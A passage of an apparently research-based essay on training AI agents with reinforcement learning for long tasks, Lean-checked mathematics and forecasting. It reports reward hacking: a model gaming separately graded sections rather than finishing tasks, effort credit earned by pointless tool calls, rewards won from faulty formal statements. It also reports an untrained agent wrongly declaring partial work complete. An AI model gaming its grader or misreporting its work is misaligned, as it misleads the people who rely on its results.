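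A full attempt can take more than 12 hours. Liu and colleagues therefore limited rollouts to two hours at first, then four, then six. They measured progress on PaperBench, a set of 20 papers whose authors wrote the rubrics. The model scored 38.6 out of 100 at the start, 55.9 after learning to imitate solutions by a Claude model, and 62.6 after RL.

The rubric-and-judge method works for many more tasks than *Tev*'s, but the grades are less certain. Liu and colleagues compared their training judge with PaperBench's official one on work by three other models. Both judges ranked the models in the same order, but the training judge, which used machine-written rubrics, was more generous, giving GPT-5's work 60.7 compared with the official 52.3. The matching rankings are weak evidence that the training judge is good enough for RL, because the three models differed greatly in ability, while RL depends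 on telling apart several attempts by the same model. It is more reassuring that the final scores came from the official judge, which the model had not trained against, so at least some of the improvement was not specific to the training judge.

*Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* (2026) describes 16,665 office tasks graded by both programs and a judge model. The tasks are built around real files from the internet, and each starts from an expert's account of a job, such as marking a test and grouping the pupils' mistakes. The programs check the facts in the agent's work, and the judge model assesses qualities that the programs can't measure.

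The researchers used these grades to choose 1,000 example solutions for a model to imitate, then tested the model on Agents' Last Exam, a collection of long professional tasks. The model completed 4.8% of the tasks when they chose the examples by the programs' scores alone or the judge's scores alone, and 11.4% when they used the average of the two. The average probably worked better because each grader caught faults that the other missed, but it can't reveal faults that both missed.

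### Tasks the model never completes

A good grader is no help if every attempt gets the same grade. In the group-based RL that most of these projects use, the model makes $G$ attempts at a task, with rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$. Training then adjusts the model towards or away from attempt $i$ according to its *advantage*,

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)+\epsilon},$$

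where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, every advantage is zero. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, a group contains at least one success with probability $1-(1-p)^G$.

| Success rate per attempt | Groups of 8 with a success | Groups of 24 with a success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 92% |
| 5% | 34% | 71% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 21% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 2.4% |

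*Tev* used groups of 24 attempts. Larger groups soon become impractical, since a task with a 0.1% success rate needs about 693 attempts for a 50% chance of at least one success. Even that success provides little information about the failures, because a near miss and a hopeless attempt receive the same negative advantage.

Developers can get around this by showing the model example solutions before RL begins. A stronger model attempts the tasks, and the weaker one learns to imitate its successes. In *Marathoner*, Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 40,820 successful attempts at software tasks, all produced by Kimi K3, one of the strongest open models. This method requires a person or model that can already do the task. A company training the world's best model has no better model to copy, so it has to pay people for examples or find another method.

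*Partial credit* makes failed attempts useful. *Explorer-Zero* gives a formula for how much it helps when the reward is the share of subtasks completed. If a failed attempt completes $j$ of $K$ subtasks with probability $\tilde q_j$, all $G$ failures in a group get the same score with probability $\sum_{j=0}^{K}\tilde q_j^{\,G}$. If there are three subtasks and failed attempts are equally likely to complete none, one, two or three (an attempt can complete every subtask and still fail the task), eight failures all get the same score in only about one group in 16,000, whereas with pass-or-fail rewards they always do.

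Partial credit also helped slightly in practice. *Tev* trained a small model with pass-or-fail rewards, and the model's average score on a set of computing and mathematics tasks stayed at 25 out of 100. With rewards for partial progress, it reached 29.

The third remedy is *graded difficulty*, which keeps the model working on tasks it sometimes solves. *Explorer-Zero* automates this with two models. A proposer explores a simulated environment, sets itself a task and completes it, saving the environment's state along the way. A solver then attempts the same task and earns partial credit for reaching the saved states. The proposer's reward for difficulty is highest when the solver succeeds half the time, so the tasks get harder as the solver improves. On AppWorld, a solver trained this way completed 59.7% of the test tasks, compared with 62.7% after RL on tasks written by people.

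### From office tasks to software

A model can score higher on its training tasks by learning the quirks of its tools and grader, without getting better at long work in general. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* tests whether the gains from training carry over to other tasks. The paper comes from Surge AI, which sells training data and so has a commercial interest in showing that they do.

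Surge trained an open model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on 363 of the office tasks described earlier, which fall into 27 categories, including spreadsheets, calendars and web browsing. The model rarely completed a task even in four attempts, so training had two stages. First, it imitated 3,000 high-scoring attempts by Kimi K2.6 at the same tasks. Then it practised the tasks through RL, with eight rollouts per task.

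The reward was the share of a task's conditions that the final files met. An attempt that met fewer than half could also earn an effort score of up to 0.40: 0.05 for each of its first six tool calls, 0.05 for ending normally, and 0.05 for using a variety of tools. The model received the higher of the two scores. In a trial with four attempts per task, only 16.8% of tasks had a complete success, but 82.7% had at least one score above zero.

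The second figure overstates how many tasks produced useful feedback, because it includes credit for effort. An agent that made six pointless tool calls could score as much as one that met 40% of the conditions. The effort credit may have taught the model to keep trying, but it also hid differences in real progress among the weakest attempts.

Surge had already abandoned an earlier reward that graded sections of an attempt separately. The model learned to do well in those sections instead of finishing the task. *Tev*'s formula is less vulnerable to this because its step-by-step rewards add up to the agent's final progress. An agent that undoes its own work loses the credit for it, and redoing the work only restores that credit.

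Surge then compared the model before and after training on 40 held-out office tasks and five outside tests.

| Test | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out office tasks | 10.0% | 27.5% | 17.5 |
| Toolathlon (everyday and office tools) | 22.2% | 31.8% | 9.6 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 54.8% | 60.1% | 5.3 |
| BFCL-V4 (calling software functions) | 55.7% | 59.2% | 3.5 |
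| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to software projects) | 20.5% | 26.3% | 5.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 44.9% | 47.7% | 2.8 |

The model improved on every test, but much less on the outside ones. SWE-Bench Pro is the most informative of these because the training set contained no software tasks. The model's working habits changed there too. It ran a formal test in 73.3% of its attempts, up from 37.5%, and added an average of 112 lines of code, down from 416.

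The same change appeared in office work. Before training, when the model was asked to catalogue a library, it wrote a partial file of 44 books, read the file back and declared the catalogue complete. After training, it compared two views of the data and confirmed that both listed the same 347 authors before going on. No part of the reward was specifically for such checks.

This is good evidence that skill at long tasks can carry over to a different kind of work, but it comes from a single training run, so nobody knows how much the gains would vary if Surge repeated it. The Toolathlon result is weaker than it looks because Surge reused some of that test's tools in training and considered Toolathlon scores when choosing the model and its teacher. Familiar tools can make a large difference. In *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents*, a model trained to imitate agents working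 in the program Claude Code scored 24.2 on Agents' Last Exam when it used Claude Code. A model trained on agents working in a rival program, OpenClaw, scored 16.1 under the same conditions. The OpenClaw-trained model did better on another test, which was run in OpenClaw.

Surge also didn't test the two stages separately. The model may have picked up the habit of running tests by imitating Kimi K2.6, in which case the study is weaker evidence about what a model can learn from practice alone. Performance fell when Surge continued RL for a second and third pass over the same tasks.

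The study measured the models' skill but did not establish their motives. A model that checks its work looks conscientious, but a reward-seeking model would also run tests if its score depended on them.

### How errors add up

Even a model with good habits may fail on a much longer task. If each step goes wrong independently with probability $e$ and the agent can't undo any mistake, as in the earlier 500-step example, the chance of completing $n$ steps is $(1-e)^n$, which falls to one half at

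$$n_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-e)} \approx \frac{0.69}{e}.$$

An agent that is 99% reliable at each step has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% reliable has a 50% chance of completing 693. If the user needs an 80% chance of success, the limits fall to 22 and 223 steps. A time horizon measured at 50% success therefore overstates how long a job the user can safely hand over.

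If the agent notices and repairs a share $r$ of its mistakes, only $e(1-r)$ of its steps leave lasting damage. An agent that makes a mistake in 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten also has an even chance of completing 693 steps without lasting damage, if we ignore the extra steps that repairs take. On a long task, the habit of running tests may therefore matter as much as making fewer mistakes.

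The model no longer holds if the agent can check the whole result at the end and has time to fix any errors. A programmer with a thorough set of tests can make hundreds of mistakes and still deliver working code. Success then depends on finding and fixing the mistakes, and the number of steps matters much less.

The model remains useful for mistakes that the agent can't see or can't undo, such as emailing the wrong client. Fixing one mistake can also cause another, as in one of Surge's examples. Before training, the agent had to plan a timetable using only second-level courses. It noted the rule, broke it while correcting the total number of credits, and then declared the timetable correct.

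Averages can also mislead. Suppose an agent is 99.9% reliable per step on half of its tasks and 98% reliable per step on the rest. It completes about 52% of 100-step tasks and 30% of 500-step tasks, but the formula applied to its average reliability predicts 35% and 0.5%. Success on long tasks can therefore fall much more slowly than the simple model predicts, even though the agent is almost useless on half of the work.

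### Practising whole chains

If developers can't get enough long tasks, they could train a model on the individual steps and hope that it learns to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simple operations on data. In a single-step task, the model might have to insert the number 4 into a list. In a chained task, it has to make several insertions and deletions in a row, and it is graded only on the final list.

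He and colleagues trained one copy of a small model on single steps and another on chains, for the same number of training updates. Training on single steps improved those steps but did little for the chains, especially when the chains mixed insertions with deletions. Training on chains improved both. The copy trained on chains had more practice per update, because each chain contains several operations, but that can't fully explain its advantage. On the hardest type of task, which required combining results from separate branches, both copies were almost perfect at the single steps. As the tasks grew, the copy trained on single steps still fell to nearly zero, while the copy trained on chains also declined sharply but did much better.

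He and colleagues explain the result with a bound. If a model makes mistakes at an average rate $\varepsilon$ in single-step training, its chance of failing a chain of $T$ steps satisfies

$$\Pr[\text{failure}] \le C_T\,\varepsilon, \qquad C_T \ge T.$$

For each kind of situation, we can divide the average number of times it comes up in a correct chain by its share of the single-step training. $C_T$ is the largest of these ratios. At best it equals $T$, so a 1% error rate guarantees only that a 69-step chain fails no more than 69% of the time. The guarantee is weaker still if chains contain situations that are rare in training. There is no guarantee if they contain situations that never occur in training, just as reweighting could not account for three-month jobs when training had none. One such situation is choosing which of several available steps to take next, which single-step exercises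 never require.

He and colleagues also show that success on chains implies success on single steps, but only by assuming that a mistake in the first step always ruins the chain. An agent that repairs its mistakes could do well on chains while being unreliable on single steps.

These results favour training on chains of tasks, which developers can build from short tasks whose answers they already know. *h1* (2025) describes a method that joins school mathematics problems so that each needs the answer to an earlier one. The chains get longer as training goes on, and the model is rewarded only for the final answer.

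Zhang and colleagues chained larger pieces of work, combining five randomly chosen additions to real software projects into one task with five sets of tests. Many of the additions were more than 1,000 lines long. Adding these chains to the training raised *Marathoner*'s score from 51.3 to 54.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from 22.7 to 24.9 on FrontierSWE, a set of very hard software problems. FrontierSWE has only 17 problems, so the second gain amounts to less than half a problem. The chains also drew on a separate pool of 15,000 tasks, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra material rather than the chaining.

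*CrossEnv* (Yu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) linked tasks that affect each other. For example, an agent planning a trip has to book a restaurant that fits the flight's arrival time and the hotel's location, which it looks up in different simulated services. Training started with one service, moved to two, then to three or more, and finally to tasks where the agent also had to ask the user questions. A small model trained on linked services scored 20.0% on an outside test of general assistant work, compared with 15.4% when it was trained on one service at a time.

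Yu and colleagues also tested their models on tasks that needed 24 to 28 tool calls, though no training task needed more than 14. The two larger models improved on these longer tasks, but the improvement was in the share of checks passed, and a model can pass more checks without finishing more tasks. The smallest model got worse at the longer tasks late in training.

Doubling the length is a much smaller step than going from a day's work to three months'. Chaining also leaves out much of what makes a long project hard. A poor decision in the first task of a *Marathoner* chain has no effect on the fifth, whereas a careless choice of database in the first week of a real project can cause trouble for months. The client in a real project may also change the requirements halfway through.

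### Paid freelance work

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures progress more broadly by giving AI agents real freelance projects that people were paid to do. It counts how often evaluators judge the agent's result to be at least as good as the human professional's. In October 2025, when the index appeared, the best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects.

A higher score would show that agents can do more commercially valuable work. But we couldn't tell from it how far skill carries over from shorter tasks, because the companies behind the strongest agents rarely publish what they train on. An agent that does well may have practised on thousands of similar projects or on very few.

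Evaluators for the index also judge the work at delivery. The index does not measure whether the agent cheated along the way or how much harm a failed project would have done to the client. A website that breaks after six months counts the same as one that runs for years if both looked right when the evaluators saw them.

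## Mathematics: problems beyond human ability with checkable answers

People have to understand an essay or a freelance project to grade it, so their ability limits how reliable the grades are. Mathematics is different because a program can check a complete proof step by step, however hard the proof was to find. Mathematics is therefore a good test of whether exceeding human ability is itself an obstacle to training. The results of late 2026 are strong evidence that it isn't, although AI companies have published so little about training that nobody outside them knows how their models became so good at mathematics.

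### How a program grades a proof

Most of the recent work uses Lean, a programming language and proof checker. Its chief architect, de Moura, compares proving a theorem to playing a game (*Lean*, 2026). The board shows what the player already knows and what remains to be proved, and each move changes one or the other.

One of de Moura's examples is the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd. A number $n$ is odd if there is a whole number $k$ with $n = 2k+1$. To prove the theorem, the player has to find a whole number $m$ with $n^2 = 2m+1$. Choosing $m = 2k^2+2k$ works, because

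$$n^2 = (2k+1)^2 = 4k^2+4k+1 = 2(2k^2+2k)+1.$$

Finding $m$ takes a little thought, but checking it is routine algebra. Lean turns the player's moves into a complete proof, and a small core program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. Users can also export the proof and run it through independently written checkers, in case the kernel has a bug.

This gives a developer a verifiable reward for any statement $S$ and attempted proof $\pi$:

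$$R(S,\pi) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the kernel accepts } \pi \text{ as a proof of } S,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The formula doesn't need a reference solution or anyone's opinion of $\pi$. But someone has to write $S$, and the developer has to fix $S$ in advance and reject proofs that add assumptions. Otherwise the model could earn the reward by proving something easier or by assuming the conclusion.

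A formal proof is also harder to fake than the answer to a competition problem. Programs usually grade competition answers by comparing the final number with the known one, and a model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning or a lucky guess.

In February 2026, a test called First Proof showed how unreliable models' proofs could be without a checker. Eleven mathematicians set ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, models including GPT-5.2 Pro confidently produced proofs for all ten, but experts judged only two correct. OpenAI entered an unreleased model and, after consulting experts, thought at least six of its proofs were probably correct. Mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of the six. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges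 that it is hard to tell whether such proofs are correct without expert review. A training run needs far more grades than experts could supply.

### Climbing from solved problems to open ones

As with office tasks, a model learns nothing from problems it never solves, so it has to start with easier ones. Suppose that each level of difficulty cuts its success rate to a tenth, from 50% at level 1 to 0.05% at level 4. With 24 attempts per problem, it solves about 11% of level 3 problems at least once, but only 1% of level 4 problems. If practice on the first three levels raises its success rate at level 4 to 0.5%, then level 4 becomes as useful for training as level 3 was, and the model can progress to harder levels in the same way.

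None of this requires a person who can solve the problems, but practice at one level must improve results at the next, which is easy-to-hard generalization over a short distance. The checker shows whether results have improved, so a developer can add more problems wherever the model gets stuck. Without a checker, the model has to generalize from the hardest problems anyone can grade to the target task in one step, and nobody can measure how well it does.

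AI's progress in mathematics looks like such a climb. About five years ago, an OpenAI model scored 55% on a test of grade-school problems, while children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%. By 2023, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, that test was easy for OpenAI's best model, which scored 700 out of 800 on the SAT's mathematics section. Another OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* then reported new results on ten research problems. Finding all ten would have cost about $2,000 at the company's commercial rates.

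These scores come from successive models, each with more computing power and better methods than the last, so they don't show how much of the progress came from practice on checkable problems.

### The results of October and November 2026

OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems and, on October 6, 2026, published 722 manuscripts with results on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 6% of the problems the model tried. The model solved special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which a program can often check by direct calculation. Most of the others were general proofs covering infinitely many cases, which no program can check one by one.

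Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. OpenAI took back three of the papers the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A wrong sign had undermined the reasoning in one of them, as well as a construction on which the other two relied. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the three belonged to a group without Lean proofs. OpenAI also revised 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

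Lean would have rejected the wrong sign. It would also have stopped the error from spreading, because a formal proof has to include a proof of everything it relies on. This matters here because many results in the release depend on each other. For example, one manuscript proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its proof relies on two other new results from the release, and nobody had confirmed either of them when Leech and colleagues wrote.

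Mathematicians have always relied on results they haven't checked themselves, usually because they trust the author or the journal. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes this need for trust as a bottleneck that formal proofs can remove. Releasing hundreds of AI-written manuscripts at once makes the bottleneck much worse. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University thought some of OpenAI's manuscripts were so badly written that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him.

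One theorem from November illustrates every step from an open problem to a checked proof. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that two classes of calculation, VP and VNP, are different. The conjecture concerns two ways of calculating a single number from a square grid of numbers. If the rows are $a, b$ and $c, d$, the grid's *determinant* is $ad-bc$ and its *permanent* is $ad+bc$. For larger grids, both are sums of products that take one entry from each row and column. A 13-by-13 grid has more than six billion such products, as NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* points out.

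Adding a multiple of one row to another doesn't change the determinant, so a computer can turn almost half of the entries into zeros and then multiply the numbers on the diagonal. For a 13-by-13 grid, this takes fewer than 2,000 operations. Adding rows this way does change the permanent, so the method doesn't work there. Valiant conjectured that there is no efficient shortcut for the permanent. Let $L(n)$ be the smallest number of additions and multiplications that suffices to compute the permanent of any $n$-by-$n$ grid. The conjecture is that no polynomial in $n$, such as $n^3$ or $n^{100}$, is an upper bound on $L(n)$ for every $n$. VP contains the formulas that a computer can evaluate in a polynomial number of steps, and VNP is a wider class that includes the permanent.

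Testing could never settle the question, because a proof has to rule out every possible procedure, including those nobody has thought of. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic published such a proof. An internal research version of its Claude model found the argument, wrote a 70-page paper and translated the proof into Lean. The translation runs to about 73,000 lines, according to kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи*. Lean accepted the translation. Three independently built verifiers then confirmed it in an outside check, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*.

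No mathematician had checked the proof when Anthropic released it. OpenAI published its own Lean-checked proof about six hours later, and РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* reports that the two proofs take partly different approaches. Researchers had worked on the problem for 47 years, yet a program could have graded either proof as correct on the day a model produced it.

### What the developers have disclosed

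A superhuman result does not show which problems the model practised on. If OpenAI trained its model against Lean on the same open problems it later announced solving, the results show that direct practice works on superhuman tasks. If the model practised only on solved problems, they show remarkably strong easy-to-hard generalization. Either finding would refute the claim that superhuman difficulty prevents training, but only the second would be encouraging for tasks without a checker.

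OpenAI has published more about how it tested the model than about how it trained it. Most results came from one fixed procedure and took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time on average, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The exceptions included a famous result about prime numbers. OpenAI released the prompts for only ten results, along with summaries of the model's reasoning on them.

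OpenAI said in September that an internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems in "less than a month of training" (reported in Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*). That could mean OpenAI trained the model on those problems, or that it tested the model on them while training it on others.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve, which would help outsiders see what kinds of difficulty it still can't overcome. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, he also advises treating the claim that a single agent solved problems from a single prompt as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. The Lean proofs are correct even if they took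 more agents or attempts.

For the ten earlier results and the Yang–Mills problem, OpenAI used Lean to confirm proofs that its model had already found without it. In the ten earlier cases, the model found the arguments, people and the model wrote them up together, and the model then translated them into Lean. On the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics, the model had a proof in ordinary language on September 9, 2026, and the Lean version was finished on October 16, according to a company statement quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*.

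OpenAI may still have used Lean to grade the model during training. It could also have trained the model on ordinary written proofs graded by another model, which would sometimes have made mistakes. If it did the latter, a grader that was usually right was enough to teach superhuman mathematics, and the later Lean checks are good evidence that the model learned more than how to get proofs past its grader.

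### Training on easy problems and testing on hard ones

Two experiments from 2024 measured easy-to-hard generalization directly, though with models much weaker than today's. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, asked how much of the benefit of hard training examples a model gets from easy ones. They measured accuracy on hard test questions after training on easy examples, on hard examples and on none, and calculated

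$$\text{share of the gap recovered} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{none}}{\text{hard} - \text{none}}.$$

If a model scores 50% with no examples, 60% after hard ones and 58% after easy ones, it recovers 80% of the gap.

Hase and colleagues sorted questions on science, mathematics and general knowledge into easy and hard in several ways, including by school grade, experts' ratings and the number of reasoning steps. They gave the model either eight to ten examples in its prompt or 160 in a short training run. Easy examples usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap. They could work better than hard ones when the labels contained errors. For instance, when 10% of the easy answers and 20% of the hard answers were wrong, the model did better on hard questions after learning from the easy ones.

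The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. On college science and mathematics questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the performance gap and third-grade examples recovered 57%. Third grade to college was the largest difference in difficulty that Hase and colleagues tested.

Ten third-grade questions can't teach a model college physics. Hase and colleagues think the examples drew out knowledge that the model had already gained from its training text, which may even have included some of the test questions. The solution to an open problem isn't in that text, because nobody has written it down.

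Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, applied the idea to the grader. They trained one model to judge the individual steps of solutions to competition problems at difficulty levels 1 to 3 out of 5, then used it to grade another model's attempts at levels 4 and 5. This seems promising because a hard solution often consists of steps that are each fairly easy to judge. The grader helped pick out good answers when the second model made many attempts at the same problem, especially on the harder levels.

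The grader was much less useful as a reward for RL. The table shows results for small models trained on two sets of example solutions.

| Training examples | Levels 1–3, before and after RL | Levels 4–5, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | 28.2% → 45.4% | 12.2% → 14.9% |
| MetaMath | 44.1% → 53.8% | 14.9% → 16.0% |

Most of the improvement was on the easy problems. Judging by the overall scores, the test had about 260 hard problems, so the second model solved only about three more of them after RL. With a different RL method, accuracy on the hard problems fell to 10.7% when training included hard problems graded by the model. Sun and colleagues' best RL model scored 34.0% overall, slightly above the 33.0% of an earlier model trained on all five levels, mainly because it did well on easy problems.

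Generalization to longer problems also seems harder than these results suggest. Hase et al. cite a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 struggled with simple mathematical problems that needed more steps than its training examples. He et al. (2026) found the same weakness when training on single operations did little to improve performance on long chains of them. A question can be harder because it requires more knowledge, more steps or a new idea, and good results for one kind of difficulty may not apply to the others.

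Both 2024 experiments needed known answers to the hard problems to score the models. Lean now makes the experiment possible without known answers. A developer could train a model only on solved problems, then count how many of a set of open problems it proves. OpenAI's October release might already be such an experiment, but outsiders can't tell without knowing what the model trained on.

### What a formal proof leaves open

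Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may not match the question people meant to ask. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, states that $x^n+y^n=z^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. If someone leaves out "positive" when formalizing the theorem, then $0^3+1^3=1^3$ is a counterexample, and Lean will accept it as a disproof.

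Even a few such slips can have a large effect on training. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 very hard problems, and mistakes have made 20 of the statements easy. If the model solves all 20 and 1% of the rest, about two thirds of its successes come from the faulty statements. Training would mostly reward it for exploiting them, even though every proof was valid.

People can usually check a short statement even when its proof is very long. In October, OpenAI's model proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. The paper is 199 pages long, but Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition from Lean's standard library, which leaves little room for error.

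A valid formal proof may also differ from the one in the accompanying paper. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow, came with a Lean proof. Anders Hansen's team at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code probably solves the problem, but by a different argument. Mathematicians who read the paper to learn why the theorem is true would then be studying an argument that Lean hasn't checked.

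The Yang–Mills result led to a dispute over what the theorem means. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists chosen by OpenAI checked the formal statement and were satisfied that it matched the first half of the official problem, which asks for a proof that the theory exists. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page proof. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit objects that the model proved only a weak form of existence, which the official description explicitly excludes. Roughly, a proof of this kind shows that a series of approximations to the theory has a limit, but not that the limit has the properties a physical theory needs.

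Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten wrote the official description. Jaffe was one of the five physicists, and Witten called the proof a "very important milestone", so experts can disagree with Woit's reading. Woit's objection doesn't depend on an error in the proof, so Lean can't settle it.

Witten also doubts that the problem was beyond human ability. The proof builds on Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s, and Witten believes ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. By that account, the model did an enormous amount of skilled work that nobody else had been willing or able to do. Witten sees no similar starting point for the second half of the problem and expects it to take much longer.

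A Lean check also shows only that a proof is correct, not that anyone cares about the theorem. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the October manuscripts in number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Several mathematicians found some of the questions so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they suspected the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not reply when *Scientific American* asked about this.

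### Whether very hard problems teach judgement

Some people hope that learning to prove very hard theorems would also teach a model mathematical judgement. To prove a theorem that takes months, a model would have to learn which lemmas (minor results used to prove larger ones) are worth proving, whereas a model that practises on a list of short lemmas doesn't have to decide this.

The objection is that a model without this judgement would almost never succeed, and so would have nothing to learn from. Suppose a proof requires 20 choices of what to try next, any wrong choice ruins the attempt, and the model chooses correctly a third of the time. It would then succeed in about one attempt in 3.5 billion.

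Training on gradually harder problems is one way around this. On proofs that need only two such choices, the same model succeeds in one attempt in nine. If practice raises its rate of good choices to 60%, it completes about 8% of proofs with five choices. At 80%, it completes about 1% of proofs with 20 choices, which is enough to learn from if the developer can run a few hundred attempts at each problem.

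This works only if judgement learned on short proofs remains good on longer ones. Sceptics have argued that it won't, because a long proof has many parts that depend on each other and RL mostly strengthens abilities the model already has. On this view, training should stall once problems become complex enough.

Models have now produced proofs hundreds of pages long, a length at which sceptics had reason to worry that training would stall. According to Root.cz, several of the November results also share a new framework based on the geometry of tensors, so the models are finding tools that work on more than one problem. These results make it hard to maintain that AI can't learn to plan a long proof, but they don't prove that practice on harder and harder problems was responsible, because the training methods are secret.

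Practice at proving theorems still rewards only the judgement needed to choose steps towards a theorem that somebody has already stated. A model gets as much reward for proving a trivial theorem as for proving an important one, so it can learn only indirectly which theorems are worth proving, from patterns in the problems that people chose for it.

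## Forecasting: answers that arrive late

Lean can grade a proof as soon as a model writes it, but nobody can grade a forecast of next year's election until the result is known. After that, anyone can grade it, so forecasting lets us study delay separately from the other obstacles. Developers can avoid most of the wait in training by asking a model about past events whose outcomes it doesn't know.

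### Training on events that have already happened

A language model's knowledge ends at roughly the date of its latest training text. Anything that happened afterwards is still in the future for the model, even though people know the result. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, describe how to train on such events:

1. Choose a date and collect only news published by then.
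2. Write a question about something that was still undecided on that date but has since been settled.
3. Ask the model to read the news, reason about the question and give a probability.
4. Have a separate model, which can read later news but can't see the forecasts, establish what happened.
5. Score the forecast against the outcome, and use RL to favour the reasoning that led to better scores.

A question that took months to settle in the world now takes seconds to grade.

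Most of these projects use some form of the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast $p$ and the outcome $y$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model gives a bill a 70% chance of passing. It scores $(0.7-1)^2 = 0.09$ if the bill passes and $(0.7-0)^2 = 0.49$ if it fails. A model that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Honest forecasts get the best average score. If the bill's real chance is $q$, the average is

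$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The last term is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove, and the first is zero only when $p=q$. If $q$ is 70%, a forecast of 70% averages 0.21, while a forecast of 100% averages 0.30. A reward for naming the more likely outcome would treat forecasts of 51% and 99% the same. When Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) rewarded accuracy alone in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, their model's stated confidence became so unreliable that the model would have scored better by claiming no confidence.

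A single outcome is still a noisy grade, because an overconfident forecast of 95% scores better than an honest 70% whenever the bill passes. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) measured the effect of this noise by training copies of a small model on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. The first copy earned more reward the closer it came to the answer. For the second, Levy treated the answer as a probability and replaced it with a random result, so an answer of 40 had a 40% chance of becoming 100 and otherwise became 0. After 512 problems, the first copy solved about 75% and the second about 65% on average. A third copy, rewarded only for formatting its answers properly, solved about 67.5%, so training with noisy grades usually gave worse results than training with no grades for accuracy.

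Levy later acknowledged a flaw in the method that weakens this result. The standard group-based RL formula divides each advantage by the spread of scores in the group, which distorts the forecast probabilities. Suppose an event has a 90% chance and two rollouts forecast 85% and 95%. If the event happens, the higher forecast scores better by 0.02. If it doesn't, the lower one scores better by 0.18. The event is nine times as likely to happen as not, which offsets the ninefold difference in margins, so neither forecast has an advantage on average. Dividing by the spread makes both margins count equally, so the higher forecast comes out ahead on average and training pushes the forecasts towards 100%.

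### What the experiments found

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) saw this happen in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. With the division, 39.3% of their model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it. They trained a fairly small model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events and the price serves as the crowd's probability. They added about 100,000 machine-written questions, and showed the model each question only once, in date order. On 1,265 later questions, the model's Brier score was 0.190 when they combined seven forecasts per question, down from 0.215 before training. The market scored 0.151, so training closed about 40% of the gap between the model and the market.

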